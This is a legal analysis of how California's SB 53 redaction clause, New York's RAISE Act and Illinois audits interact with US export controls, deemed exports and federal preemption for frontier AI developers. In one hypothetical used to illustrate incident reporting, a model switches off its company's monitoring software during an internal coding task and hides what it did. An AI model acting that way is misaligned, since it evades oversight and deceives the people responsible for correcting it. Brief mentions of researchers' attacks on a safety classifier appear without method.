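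A more serious difficulty is that a large developer must keep the promises in its own framework. If the framework promised that a particular British institute would retest every model each quarter, an order like this one could prevent the developer from keeping that promise without a licence. The developer could ask BIS for the licence, use American testers, or amend the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days. A framework that does not depend on any one group of testers would be wiser.

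SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model. Adding Anthropic's new classifier probably does not meet that standard, because the classifier is a separate system that screens requests. Anthropic still described the change publicly on 30 June. It explained how the classifier affected attackers and ordinary users, but did not publish the prompts that the Amazon researchers had used.

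## What may a developer withhold under the state laws?

Under SB 53, a developer may redact its public safety documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must explain each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the redacted text for five years. A developer that finds export-controlled technology in a draft can therefore almost always remove it without breaking California law. The greater risk is that a developer will remove too much, because SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to review the redacted text.

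### The five grounds

California's redaction clause, section 22757.12(f) of the Business and Professions Code as enacted in 2025, applies to documents that a developer publishes "to comply with this section". These are its framework, any revised framework with the reasons for the change, and its transparency reports. The clause does not mention the confidential filings to state officials.

| Ground | Text a developer might remove |
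|---|---|
| The developer's trade secrets | An unpublished method for training a safety classifier |
| The developer's cybersecurity | The location of the servers that hold unreleased weights |
| Public safety | Working laboratory detail from a model's answer |
| The national security of the United States | A flaw that the model found in software the armed forces use |
| Compliance with any federal or state law | A classified test score that officials shared with the company |

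The first two grounds protect only the developer's own secrets and systems. If an outside testing firm supplied a confidential method, the developer would need another ground to withhold it. It might cite compliance with federal or state law, because trade secret law often forbids a company to reveal what others told it in confidence. A confidentiality agreement alone is a less certain basis, since a contract is not a federal or state law.

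A developer also cannot redact information merely because foreign law requires secrecy. For example, if a British institute shared test results with an American developer on conditions imposed by British secrecy law, the developer could not redact them on that ground. It could probably cite public safety if the results were dangerous.

SB 53 does not define public safety or national security, and a developer can cite either one to withhold information without a finding from a federal official. The developer makes the first judgement itself, though it may know less about military risks than the government does.

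Under the California clause, a developer "may" redact, so any penalty for publishing too much would have to come from another law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but it "shall not include" information under the same five headings.

### Can a developer cite export controls?

A redaction has to be "necessary" for one of the five purposes, which in ordinary English is a strict standard. A company that blacks out a whole page to hide one number has withheld more than it needs to, and avoiding embarrassment about a poor test result is not one of the five purposes.

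Courts sometimes read "necessary" more loosely. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the US Supreme Court read the word in the Constitution to include things that are merely useful or convenient. A California court would have some reason to read it more strictly in SB 53, because the Legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency and told courts to construe the act liberally in favour of its purposes.

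As BIS reads the EAR, a developer needs no licence to post technology on a public website, because posting makes it "published". On that reading, the developer does not have to redact anything to comply with the EAR, and the Attorney General could object that a redaction citing the EAR was unnecessary.

A developer would be unwise to depend on the argument that it should not have to risk violating export controls for the sake of one sentence in a safety report. The argument is weaker than it first appears, although a judge might well accept it, because BIS's view rests partly on guidance and a wilful violation can lead to prison.

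Compliance with federal law is a much better ground in three other cases:

- The text contains military technical data, which the ITAR may forbid a company to post without approval.
- The text contains classified information.
- BIS has changed its rules so that publishing a certain kind of information does require a licence, as it did for some firearm files.

The difficulty with the EAR should seldom matter in practice. Unpublished detail that would help someone grow a listed pathogen or write an exploit is usually dangerous as well as controlled, so the developer can cite public safety or national security. Those grounds apply whether or not the EAR would have allowed publication. Controlled detail that is commercially valuable but not obviously dangerous, such as part of a chip design, is a harder case, but the developer can normally cite its trade secrets.

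### Explaining a redaction

A developer that redacts a document must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in every published version, which means saying what kind of material it removed and why. An unexplained black bar does not meet this duty, and a general notice on the first page that the company has removed sensitive information probably does not either.

The duty to explain a redaction applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". If a model has found an unrepaired flaw in a web browser, naming the browser in the explanation might lead attackers to the flaw. The developer could write just that it had removed details of an unrepaired software flaw. For classified material, it might be able to say almost nothing.

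Suppose a large developer is writing up the biology test from the earlier example. The draft's last sentence gives an unpublished growing condition that a specialist supplied when correcting one of the model's answers. The developer could publish the following paragraph.

> The model answered 34 of 50 questions about producing a dangerous pathogen correctly, which was above our threshold of 30. It planned experiments well but often failed to recover when one went wrong. We added safeguards before release. [One sentence redacted.]
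>
> *Redaction note: The missing sentence contains laboratory detail from a specialist's correction of one answer. We removed it to protect public safety, because it could help someone grow the pathogen. It does not affect the score or our assessment of the risk.*

The note's first sentence gives the character of the redaction, and the second gives the justification. SB 53 does not require the third sentence, but readers can learn from it whether they can still rely on the result. The company could face a penalty if that sentence is materially false. The note cites public safety, not export law, for the reason just given.

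A note saying only "Redacted for safety reasons" would be inadequate, because a reader could not tell whether the company had removed a laboratory instruction or an alarming score. Removing the score would be harder to defend than removing the instruction, because a large developer has to summarise the results of its risk assessments, and a score such as 34 out of 50 does not tell anyone how to grow a pathogen.

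The company must then keep the withheld sentence for five years. SB 53 does not say when the five years begin, though the date of publication is the natural choice. The sentence remains subject to the EAR throughout.

### When leaving something out is not a redaction

The developer in this example could more simply have deleted the sentence before finishing the report and published the rest with no black bar or note. SB 53 requires only a summary of the test, and a summary can omit laboratory detail without being incomplete. The act does not define "redaction", but the word ordinarily means removing text from a document that would otherwise contain it.

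Frameworks are different because a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the four verbs most naturally refer to the same document. If employees follow a 40-page framework and the public gets a 12-page version, the company has arguably removed 28 pages and should explain why. It could answer that the longer document is internal instructions for carrying out the framework. That answer would be reasonable if the omitted material were a list of server passwords, but less reasonable if it were the thresholds at which the company promises to act.

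This gives developers an incentive to write vague reports. A developer that redacts a detailed report must explain the redactions and keep records. It can avoid both duties by leaving the details out from the start, and readers then cannot see that anything is missing.

### Who can check, and what does a wrong redaction cost?

SB 53 does not require a developer to send the unredacted text to anyone, and it does not entitle the Attorney General to see it on request. The Attorney General could still try to obtain it through general investigative powers or by demanding it during a lawsuit. Either course requires some reason to suspect the company, and a well-written redaction note may not provide one.

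Suspicions are most likely to come from employees, because SB 53 protects those who work on critical incidents when they report violations. An engineer who knows that a "public safety" redaction hides a failed test could use this protection. A contractor who ran the same test would not be covered, because the Legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions before passing the bill.

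Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A document with an unnecessary redaction, or without the required explanation, is arguably not compliant. The act does not specify whether ten bad redactions in one report would count as one violation or ten. Large developers have annual revenues above $500 million, so one maximum penalty would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

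SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could include a dishonest redaction note. The Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It has no matching exemption for unnecessary redactions made in good faith, though a court would presumably treat an honest mistake as less severe.

The penalty provision covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer would not face this penalty for redacting its transparency report without good reason. However, its report has to contain only basic facts, and little in them is worth hiding.

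These penalties give companies a reason to be cautious about publishing. The worst likely result of withholding too much is a fine the company can easily afford, but if it publishes military technical data without approval, its staff could face criminal charges, so a lawyer who is unsure about a sentence will usually advise removing it.

### The clause's origin in SB 1047

California's legislature had passed a stronger version of this arrangement a year earlier, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, had introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required developers of very expensive models to write a "safety and security protocol", the forerunner of the frontier AI framework.

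Under the June 2024 version of the bill, a developer would have given its protocol to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Anthropic (2024) opposed creating the agency and, in its letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, proposed that developers instead publish a version of the protocol, "redacted as appropriate", and keep a copy for five years.

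The final bill had no Frontier Model Division and required a redacted public protocol. Anthropic may have brought about that change. Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Governor on 21 August that the Legislature had adopted many of its amendments and left out many others, but this does not establish that Anthropic proposed the redaction clause.

The Legislature added a safeguard that was not in Anthropic's proposal. Under the final text of SB 1047 (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions*, 2024), the Attorney General would have received the redacted protocol and could have asked for the full one, which would have been exempt from public records requests. The same rules would have applied to the report of a yearly outside audit.

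| | SB 1047, as passed and vetoed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a redaction | "Reasonably necessary" | "Necessary" |
| Grounds | Public safety; trade secrets; confidential information under state and federal law | Trade secrets; cybersecurity; public safety; national security; compliance with any federal or state law |
| Explanation to the public | None required by the redaction clause | Kind of material and reason, as far as is safe |
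| Who may see the full text | The Attorney General on request; the auditor as needed | Nobody outside the company has an express right |
| How long the developer keeps it | While the model is available for use, plus five years | Five years |

A reader of a redacted document learns more under SB 53, because the company has to explain what is missing, though an official would have learned more under SB 1047. SB 53's shorter retention period is also a loss, since a company may destroy the unredacted text while people are still using the model.

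SB 53 lets a developer publish a redacted document and requires it to keep the full text for five years, but not to file it. In this respect, the law is closer to Anthropic's letter than to the bill the Legislature passed in 2024.

SB 1047 would also have required more technical detail in the protocol. Developers would have had to describe several matters "in detail", including how their tests dealt with later modifications to the model, and to write the protocol specifically enough for an outsider to tell whether they had followed it. Such a protocol would have been more likely than an SB 53 framework to contain controlled technology, so developers would have had more need for SB 1047's redaction clause.

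### Did opponents think disclosure would expose secrets?

Opponents of SB 1047 often mentioned national security, but publication was not their main complaint. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent on behalf of a coalition of business groups, objected to the bill's liability rules, its identity checks on cloud customers and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, but not to publishing a redacted protocol.

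Two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA, told the Governor in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would weaken national security because liability would hold back American companies and users would turn to less safe foreign models. OpenAI argued that federal agencies were better placed than a state to manage the national security risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This argument is about who should regulate, and it would apply even if developers published nothing.

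Anthropic warned in its July letter that the bill's whistleblower provisions were so broad that they could lead to spurious complaints that exposed intellectual property. But two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) that the bill struck a careful balance, because developers could redact sensitive information and the bill protected only employees who went to government officials. SB 53 follows a similar approach and exempts employees' reports to the state from public records requests.

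The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, made the most direct objection in 2025. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces its argument that detailed transparency reports would help malicious actors exploit "disclosed model weaknesses or mitigation gaps". The association did not think redaction would solve the problem, because even describing and justifying a redaction might reveal vulnerabilities or business strategy.

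If a developer's last four reports each contained a redaction about attacks on power stations, a foreign intelligence service could guess where the model was becoming more capable. But the developer may explain a redaction more vaguely when a fuller explanation would do harm. The bill already allowed this in July 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out a redaction clause from that month that is almost identical to the one now in force.

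The Chamber of Progress was also arguing at least partly against an older draft, since it criticised a $100 million threshold for computing costs that is not in the enacted law. The Legislature left the redaction clause unchanged but reduced what developers had to publish. In July the bill required a protocol "in specific detail" and the results of any risk assessment. The final act requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic and to summarise the assessments. The earlier bill would also have required developers to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, while the final act has them send confidential summaries to the state. According to the committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the Legislature made these changes to meet opponents' concerns.

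There is therefore little reason to worry that SB 53 forces companies to reveal dangerous secrets. The deadline also creates little difficulty. A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases the model, when the State Department may still be deciding whether one paragraph contains military technical data. The developer can redact that paragraph, release the model and restore the text if the department decides it doesn't contain such data. Like any redaction clause, the one in SB 53 cannot help a company that fails to notice a controlled detail.

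### Could developers hide too much?

The worry that developers can withhold too much is better founded than the worry that they must disclose too much. In a California Senate press release about the bill, Wiener's office explained the redactions as a way to protect intellectual property. The enacted grounds for redaction are much broader, and a company can find a plausible one for nearly any uncomfortable passage about biology or hacking.

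If a developer's safeguards stopped only 60% of attempts to get weapons advice from its model, the developer could cite public safety to withhold the figure, arguing that publishing it would encourage attackers. The argument is not absurd, but customers, the public and a legislature deciding whether to pass a stricter law all have an obvious interest in the figure. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the percentage and redact the methods that worked. If the developer redacted both, the Attorney General might never learn that redacting the percentage was unnecessary.

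In July 2025, the Assembly committee compared unsupervised developers to students grading their own exams. Its amendments would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the Legislature dropped the audit requirement in September. Auditors could have asked developers about their redactions, though they might not have examined every one.

Public evidence of how companies use the clause is also hard to gather. In 2026 only California's act was in force, and it doesn't create a register of redactions or require developers to notify the state when they withhold something. A researcher would have to read each company's frameworks and reports, including replaced versions, to find out which companies have redacted material, on what grounds, and whether any has cited export controls.

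Even a complete count of redactions would miss most of what companies withhold. For example, Anthropic did not have to mark the Amazon researchers' unpublished prompts as redacted, because SB 53 does not require a developer to publish such prompts. It was sensible to keep them private because they might have helped other attackers. But a report with no redactions may still omit a great deal, and the company that published it may be less candid than one that redacted several passages.

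### New York and Illinois

Redaction is likely to matter more under New York's RAISE Act than under California's law, because the RAISE Act requires a framework to cover each topic "in detail". In California, a developer can avoid a sensitive subject by keeping its framework general. In New York, a framework that is too general may not comply, and the developer may have to write the detail down before deciding what it can lawfully remove.

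A developer will probably want to post one framework for all three states, but it should check each redaction against each act, because California's permission to redact something does not bind the officials who enforce the law in New York or Illinois. The safest single framework withholds only what all three acts allow.

The 2025 version of the RAISE Act required independent audits, as the Assembly committee noted when comparing the bill with SB 53. The amended act dropped that requirement, which leaves only Illinois with one.

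The Illinois audits fill much of the gap that California left. From 2028, an outside auditor will be able to compare a developer's public framework with the full one. If the developer uses the same framework in every state, the auditor will in effect also see the text behind its California redactions. An auditor who found that a "national security" redaction concealed an ordinary missed deadline could report it in the audit.

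The public might not see that finding in full, because the company may redact the auditor's report before posting it and could try to remove the passage that criticises the company. This would be riskier than in California, because the auditor would know exactly what was missing.

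## Can a confidential report to a state or an auditor be an export?

A confidential report can be an export if it contains controlled technology and a foreign person reads it. The EAR's exclusion for published information covers a report on a public website, but not one that only officials or auditors can open. A state government is not a foreign person, so a developer in San Francisco can send controlled technology to Sacramento without exporting it. But if an official there on a work visa reads a controlled passage, the EAR treat that as an export to the official's home country.

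California's confidential filings are short and rarely need to include controlled technology. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 carry more risk, because auditors can ask for the files underlying a developer's public documents.

### Which readers count as foreign

*Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's list in the EAR, has no general exception for state officials or auditors. The developer therefore has to consider each person who will read a document.

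According to the *Deemed Export FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which date from before 2013, green card holders and refugees do not count as foreign. The developer needs a licence for a foreign reader only if the technology would need one for export to that reader's country. BIS generally goes by the reader's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an Indian citizen who has settled permanently in Britain counts as British, even during a visit to the United States.

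The military rules are stricter on this point. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports*, the State Department considers a person's country of birth as well as current citizenship.

| Channel | What is in it | Who reads it | Can the developer redact it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of internal-use risks, California | Summary of the developer's own assessments | Emergency Services staff who need to know | No express right, but the developer writes the summary |
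| Critical safety incident report, California | Basic facts and a short description | Emergency Services, and possibly other officials | No express right, but the developer writes the report |
| Whistleblower report | Whatever the employee chooses | State or federal officials, or certain people inside the company | No |
| Outside evaluation | Whatever the contract provides | The evaluator's staff | Yes, subject to the contract |
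| Illinois audit | All materials the auditor reasonably needs | The auditor's staff | No, but the developer can set security rules |

### Filing a report with California

*California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes the online portal where developers file their internal-use summaries and incident reports. Members of the public can also report incidents there.

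SB 53's redaction clause covers only published documents, but a developer has little need to redact these filings. Suppose a model switched off the company's monitoring software during an internal coding task and hid what it had done. The developer could report this in two sentences, without attaching the model's full log. If it did attach the log, and the log contained an unpublished method for writing exploits, the filing might include technology controlled under ECCN 4E001.c, the entry for know-how about intrusion software.

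The EAR's exclusion for cyber incident response might cover that attachment, because the portal belongs to a state centre that helps coordinate responses to cyberattacks. The developer would have to show that the centre needed the method to deal with the incident. The entry for biological technology has no similar exclusion.

Officials may call with questions. An engineer who explains a controlled method over the phone releases it just as she would by email, so she should first find out who is listening.

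The 24-hour warning about an imminent danger is the hardest report to control. It may go to a local police force, and the developer would not have time to get a licence first. The officer who receives it may be a foreign person, because in 2023 California stopped requiring police officers to be citizens or to have applied for citizenship. The developer can still name a dangerous pathogen and say where it might be and how doctors treat exposure, since none of this helps anyone produce it.

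### Storing the report and passing it on

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to internal-use summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". This limit does not replace the EAR's licence requirements, which could still apply if the state scientist best qualified to judge a summary is a foreign national.

State officials may also pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to other parts of government, according to the text of SB 53 on CounselStack. They must first "strongly consider" risks such as those to national security, but they may share a report despite them. Export controls are not on the list of risks. Officials might reasonably decide that a trusted toxicologist at a state laboratory poses no danger, yet still need a licence to show that person a controlled passage.

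The centre that runs the portal normally shares information more widely. Its general duties, listed on CounselStack, include coordinating with utilities, universities and nongovernmental organisations. The statute's text on FindLaw requires it to safeguard sensitive information and business confidentiality when it does so. SB 53 has a shorter, more specific list of recipients, so the better reading is that the centre should not send incident reports to utilities or private groups. It could still warn them about a danger without forwarding the report.

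Storage can cause an export even if nobody reads the file, for example if the state's cloud company keeps a backup in Ireland. The EAR's exception for end-to-end encryption could cover the backup, but not if the cloud company can decrypt it. Many online services hold their customers' keys, so the state would need to check this. Cal OES calls its portal secure, but the portal's page has no description of the encryption. The exception also does not cover files intentionally stored in a Country Group D:5 country, such as China or Russia, though files that only pass through one over the internet do not count as stored there.

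If the exception applies, a foreign technician who can copy the encrypted file but cannot read it has not received a release. The exception does not cover a foreign official who opens and reads the file.

### Can the public demand the report?

SB 53 exempts these confidential reports from California's public records act. Federal export law might not keep them secret without an express exemption, as a Texas university found in 2005.

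Someone asked Texas Tech University for records of a study it was conducting for the US Army on biological toxin mixtures. The university argued that the Arms Export Control Act, the statute that authorizes the ITAR, made the records confidential. In ruling *OR2005-04168* (2005), the Attorney General of Texas disagreed, because the act controls imports and exports and does not expressly make information confidential. The university had also promised the Army secrecy, but a public body in Texas cannot override the records law by contract.

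The university could withhold some of the research under a Texas statute that protects work with commercial potential. The Attorney General did not decide whether the records contained controlled technical data, and the ruling does not bind California. Still, the ruling is a good reason for a state that collects technical reports to write an exemption into the law, as California and Illinois have done.

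A court can also separate technical detail from the rest of a document. In the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Beau Hodai v. the City of Tucson and Tucson Police Department* (2016), Hodai asked for police records about Stingray, a device for tracking mobile phones. An FBI agent stated that even minor details could help people defeat the device. The court let the police withhold sheets on how to operate it, but sent the case back so the trial judge could order the release of a redacted training presentation. The court applied Arizona's records law, not export controls, but officials could divide an incident report in the same way.

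### Whistleblowers and outside evaluators

A whistleblower's report is less predictable than a company's. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois act specifies what it must contain, and an employee might send an entire test transcript.

Sending the transcript to an American official in California is not an export, even if the employee is a German engineer on a work visa. She must already have had lawful access to it, though. The whistleblower laws restrict what her employer can do to her but do not give her a federal export licence, so she could still break the EAR by taking the transcript home to Berlin before reporting the problem.

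Reports inside the company can also reach foreign readers. The Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to share what employees report with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company may need to give a director who lives in London a version without the technical detail.

A developer's contract with an outside evaluator determines what the developer sends. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but not to give them any particular file. The developer can withhold a page containing export-controlled information, although this may make it harder for the evaluator to find a problem.

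The need for a licence can depend on an evaluator's employer as well as their nationality. BIS gives the example of an American company sharing technology with an Indian specialist on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. Because the specialist still works for that organisation, BIS treats sharing technology with the specialist as sharing it with the employer. The company therefore needs a licence even though the technology is not controlled for India.

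A foreign institute that lawfully receives controlled technology also has to consider which of its own staff may see it. Under section 734.20 of the EAR, a British institute can generally show the technology to permanent employees who are nationals only of countries in Country Group A:5, a list of US partners, if it does so in one of those countries or in the United States. For other permanent employees, one option is to screen them for contacts with Country Group D:5 countries and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement. The institute must keep the screening records for at least five years.

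These rules concern technology and source code. An order like the one in June 2026, which shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, can also bar a foreign evaluator from using the model.

### What an Illinois auditor can see

Illinois auditors will check whether a large developer has met its duties on frameworks, transparency reports and related matters. The developer must give them access to the unredacted versions of its published documents and to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit.

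The developer can impose security rules to protect its secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act's examples include limits on note-taking and copying and a requirement to read documents on the developer's premises, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

Those measures do not prevent a deemed export by themselves. Under the EAR, a foreign auditor's inspection of a controlled page is enough for a release, even if the auditor reads it in a locked room and cannot take notes. The developer also needs a rule that keeps the page from anyone whose access requires a licence. The act does not mention such a rule, but its list of examples is open-ended, and protecting national security is one of the permitted purposes. The audit firm would still have access through its other staff.

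A rule that only US citizens may join the audit would be stricter than the EAR, which allow permanent residents and refugees to read the same material. An audit firm that refused to hire them might break federal law on citizenship discrimination. BIS points out that the EAR do not regulate hiring.

The audit firm's nationality matters too. A company that is neither incorporated nor organised to do business in the United States is a foreign person, so giving a controlled file to a London firm with no US entity could require a licence even if the firm sent an American to read it.

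State officials will usually see less than the auditor. The developer sends the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency a redacted copy of the audit report, and the act gives them access, on request, to only a redacted version. Any unredacted report or auditor's notes that reach them are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act.

### Technology control plans

Public universities have long had to keep controlled information from some of their own staff and students. East Tennessee State University's *Deemed Exports* warns that laboratory tours, telephone calls, shared computer files and visual inspections can release technology. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a University of Tennessee professor who had given Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to military technical data from drone research for the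 Air Force. He was sentenced to four years in prison.

Universities and companies often manage this risk with a technology control plan, a written procedure for keeping controlled information from people without permission to see it. BIS requires a plan with some licence applications and looks for six elements in it. The right-hand column shows how a state office could apply them to incident reports.

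| Element | Possible use in a state office |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | A senior official takes responsibility for export compliance |
| Physical security | Staff read technical attachments in a locked room |
| Information security | The system opens those attachments only for named users |
| Personnel screening | The office checks whether each user would need a licence |
| Training | Staff learn that a conversation can be an export |
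| Self-evaluation | Someone reviews the access records regularly |

SB 53 does not require the Office of Emergency Services to have such a plan. A simpler precaution is to ask developers not to send controlled technology unless the office needs it. A plan can keep a foreign employee away from a controlled file, but it does not replace a licence because it cannot authorise that employee to read the file.

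### An audit team with one foreign member

Suppose a Chicago firm is auditing a developer in San Francisco in 2028. The team has two US citizens, a Chinese citizen with a green card and a Brazilian citizen with a work visa. They want to confirm that the model answered 34 of 50 biology questions correctly, as the transparency report states, so they ask for the unredacted test transcript. A specialist has found that three of its pages contain technology covered by ECCN 1E001, and the developer's lawyer concludes that releasing those pages to the Brazilian team member requires a licence.

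The two US citizens and the green card holder can read the whole transcript under the EAR. The developer and the firm can keep the audit lawful by taking these steps:

1. **Decide what the auditors need.** The specialist's marks and a sample of harmless answers may be enough to check the score. If the auditors reasonably need the three pages, the developer must provide them.
2. **Rule out military data.** If the ITAR cover any page, the developer has to apply the State Department's rules instead.
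3. **Check the team before it arrives.** The firm must name the audit's personnel in its report anyway. It may also have considered export controls when it sponsored the Brazilian's visa, since the New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* describes a certification on the I-129 visa form. The firm should check again if it was not expecting biological work at the time.
4. **Make two copies.** The Brazilian auditor receives a copy without the three pages. The other three read the full transcript at the developer's office and leave it there.
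5. **Limit what colleagues tell each other.** They can tell the Brazilian that the score is correct, but not how to grow the pathogen.
6. **Keep the technology out of the firm's files.** The audit report has to describe the nature of the information reviewed, which the firm can do without copying it. Otherwise, a foreign partner who checks the draft might receive the technology too.
7. **Record who saw the three pages.** If BIS later asks, the developer and the firm can show that the Brazilian did not read them.

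The result could change if the Brazilian also held Portuguese citizenship. If he had become Portuguese after he was Brazilian, BIS would normally treat a release to him as an export to Portugal. Portugal belongs to the Australia Group, so the developer would probably not need a licence. If he had been Portuguese first and then become Brazilian, the developer would probably need one.

The plan works less well if the Brazilian is the team's only biologist, because the firm must have the expertise to do the audit. The firm could bring in another biologist, or the developer could apply for a licence. The audit is annual, so the developer should have time to apply if it starts early.

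If the developer's staff show him the pages by mistake, the developer has made the deemed export, and if one of his colleagues does so later, his firm has made it. Either can report the mistake to BIS, which generally treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce a penalty.

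## Which law prevails if a developer cannot obey both?

Federal law prevails. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal law displaces a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. If the EAR did forbid a developer to publish a sentence that SB 53 required, the developer would have to leave the sentence out, and California could not fine the developer for the omission.

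Such a conflict would be rare, because SB 53 lets developers redact what federal law forbids them to publish. The act therefore faces greater legal threats from Congress, which could override it by statute, and from the First Amendment, which limits what a state can make a company say, than from export controls.

### Does federal export law expressly displace state law?

Congress sometimes states in a statute that it displaces state laws on a subject, which is called express preemption. ECRA appears to contain no such clause for export controls in general. The Anti-Boycott Act, which Congress passed together with ECRA in 2018, has one for foreign boycotts. That clause, 50 U.S.C. § 4842(c), displaces state laws about joining, or giving information about, boycotts that foreign countries impose on countries friendly to the United States. It would cover a state law requiring companies to report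 whether they honoured an Arab boycott of Israel, but not one requiring a safety framework.

None of the other section headings listed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50, Chapter 58* mentions state law. They cover matters such as penalties, enforcement and "effect on other acts".

A court could infer that Congress knew how to displace state law and chose to do so only for boycotts. The Supreme Court accepted such an inference in *Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* (1995), but it also said that an express clause does not rule out implied preemption. The inference is a little weaker here because the boycott clause is in a separate part of the legislation. California can cite the lack of a broader clause as evidence, but it still has to address two kinds of implied preemption, field and conflict.

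### Has the federal government taken over the whole field?

Field preemption applies when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that states may not add their own rules, even ones that agree with federal law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime not to carry federal immigration papers, because Congress had occupied the field of alien registration.

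The result depends heavily on how a court defines the field that federal export law occupies. If California required its own licence to ship advanced chips to Brazil, it would be regulating exports, and a court would very probably block the requirement. SB 53, by contrast, regulates how developers manage and describe catastrophic risk, and it applies equally to a company whose model never leaves the United States.

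Federal export controls do not displace a state disclosure law merely because the two overlap. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court let Kansas prosecute people who had used other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms when they took jobs, although Congress closely regulates the employment of unauthorised immigrants. The Court added that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement "priorities or preferences of federal officers". BIS can displace a state law such as SB 53 with a regulation that Congress authorised it to make, but not through an official's objection alone.

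### Could state disclosure undermine export controls?

Conflict preemption takes two forms. One applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law. The other, obstacle preemption, applies when it could obey both but the state law would frustrate Congress's goals.

The strongest export-control argument against SB 53 is obstacle preemption. Under ECRA, the President and federal agencies decide which technology foreign rivals may have. Once a company publishes controlled technology, the EAR no longer cover it. A state that forces publication therefore removes federal controls for everyone, including readers in China, without the intelligence that federal officials have.

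BIS could broadly exclude published information from its controls with little risk because companies seldom give away valuable know-how, but a duty to publish would require them to disclose information even when doing so was against their interest. The June 2026 order also showed that Commerce now regards some models' abilities as a national security matter, and a report on where a model's safeguards fail could interest the same foreign users Commerce feared.

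The best reply to the argument that SB 53 frustrates federal export controls is that both federal law and SB 53 leave the decision to publish with the company. In 2016, BIS kept its exclusion for published information despite objections, and publication can hardly frustrate a federal scheme that expressly permits it. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger national security, so it does not override their interest in secrecy. Most of what SB 53 requires developers to disclose is not controlled technology.

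The reply is stronger under the current rules, but it depends on SB 53's redaction clause. A state law that required developers to post complete transcripts of weapons tests would be much easier to challenge. BIS could also strengthen the case for preemption by removing some material, such as detailed results of hacking tests, from the exclusion for published information. Federal law would then override SB 53 on those results.

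### When is it impossible to obey both?

The Supreme Court developed its rules on impossibility largely in cases about warnings on medicines. Under those rules, the result depends on whether a company can comply with state law on its own or needs federal permission first.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug, and she sued the manufacturer under state law for giving too weak a warning. Wyeth replied that the federal drug agency had approved the label. The Court ruled against Wyeth because federal rules allowed the company to strengthen the warning first and seek approval afterwards. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court ruled for makers of generic drugs, who could not obey both laws because they had to copy the brand-name label and could only ask the agency to change it. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the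 Court rejected the idea that a company can always avoid a conflict by no longer selling the product.

If SB 53 had no redaction clause and BIS required a licence to publish some detail in a safety report, the developer would be in much the same position as the generic manufacturers. It could apply for a licence but could not make BIS grant one before the model's release. California could not defend the disclosure requirement by arguing that the developer should have kept the model off the market.

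With the redaction clause, the developer is closer to Wyeth's position, because it can remove the detail without asking anyone. The clause also makes impossibility harder to claim, because the developer can obey both laws. SB 53 lets it redact any passage that federal law forbids it to publish, and the two laws do not conflict over the rest.

This reasoning applies only to public documents. SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own framework, and redaction does not remove that duty. If the developer has promised in its framework that a British institute will test the model, and BIS then issues an order barring foreigners from the model, the developer needs BIS's permission to keep its promise, as in *PLIVA*. But the developer can amend its framework, so a court might excuse a test missed in the first days after the order, but probably not one missed six months later.

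Illinois's audits are the most likely source of a real conflict because the developer cannot redact what the auditor needs. If nobody suitable at the audit firm could read the controlled pages without a licence, and BIS refused to grant one, federal law would excuse the developer from showing those pages but not from the rest of the audit.

### SB 53's clauses on federal law and federal contracts

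Under section 5(e) of SB 53, the act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The Supremacy Clause would produce that result anyway, but the phrase "to the extent" makes clear that a developer excused from one duty must still perform the others. A separate clause keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down one part.

Section 5(d) gives developers more protection than the Constitution normally does. The act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a frontier developer and a federal government entity. A contract is not ordinarily a federal law, so its terms would not usually displace a state statute. One exception is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the Supreme Court protected some military contractors from state lawsuits over designs that the government had approved.

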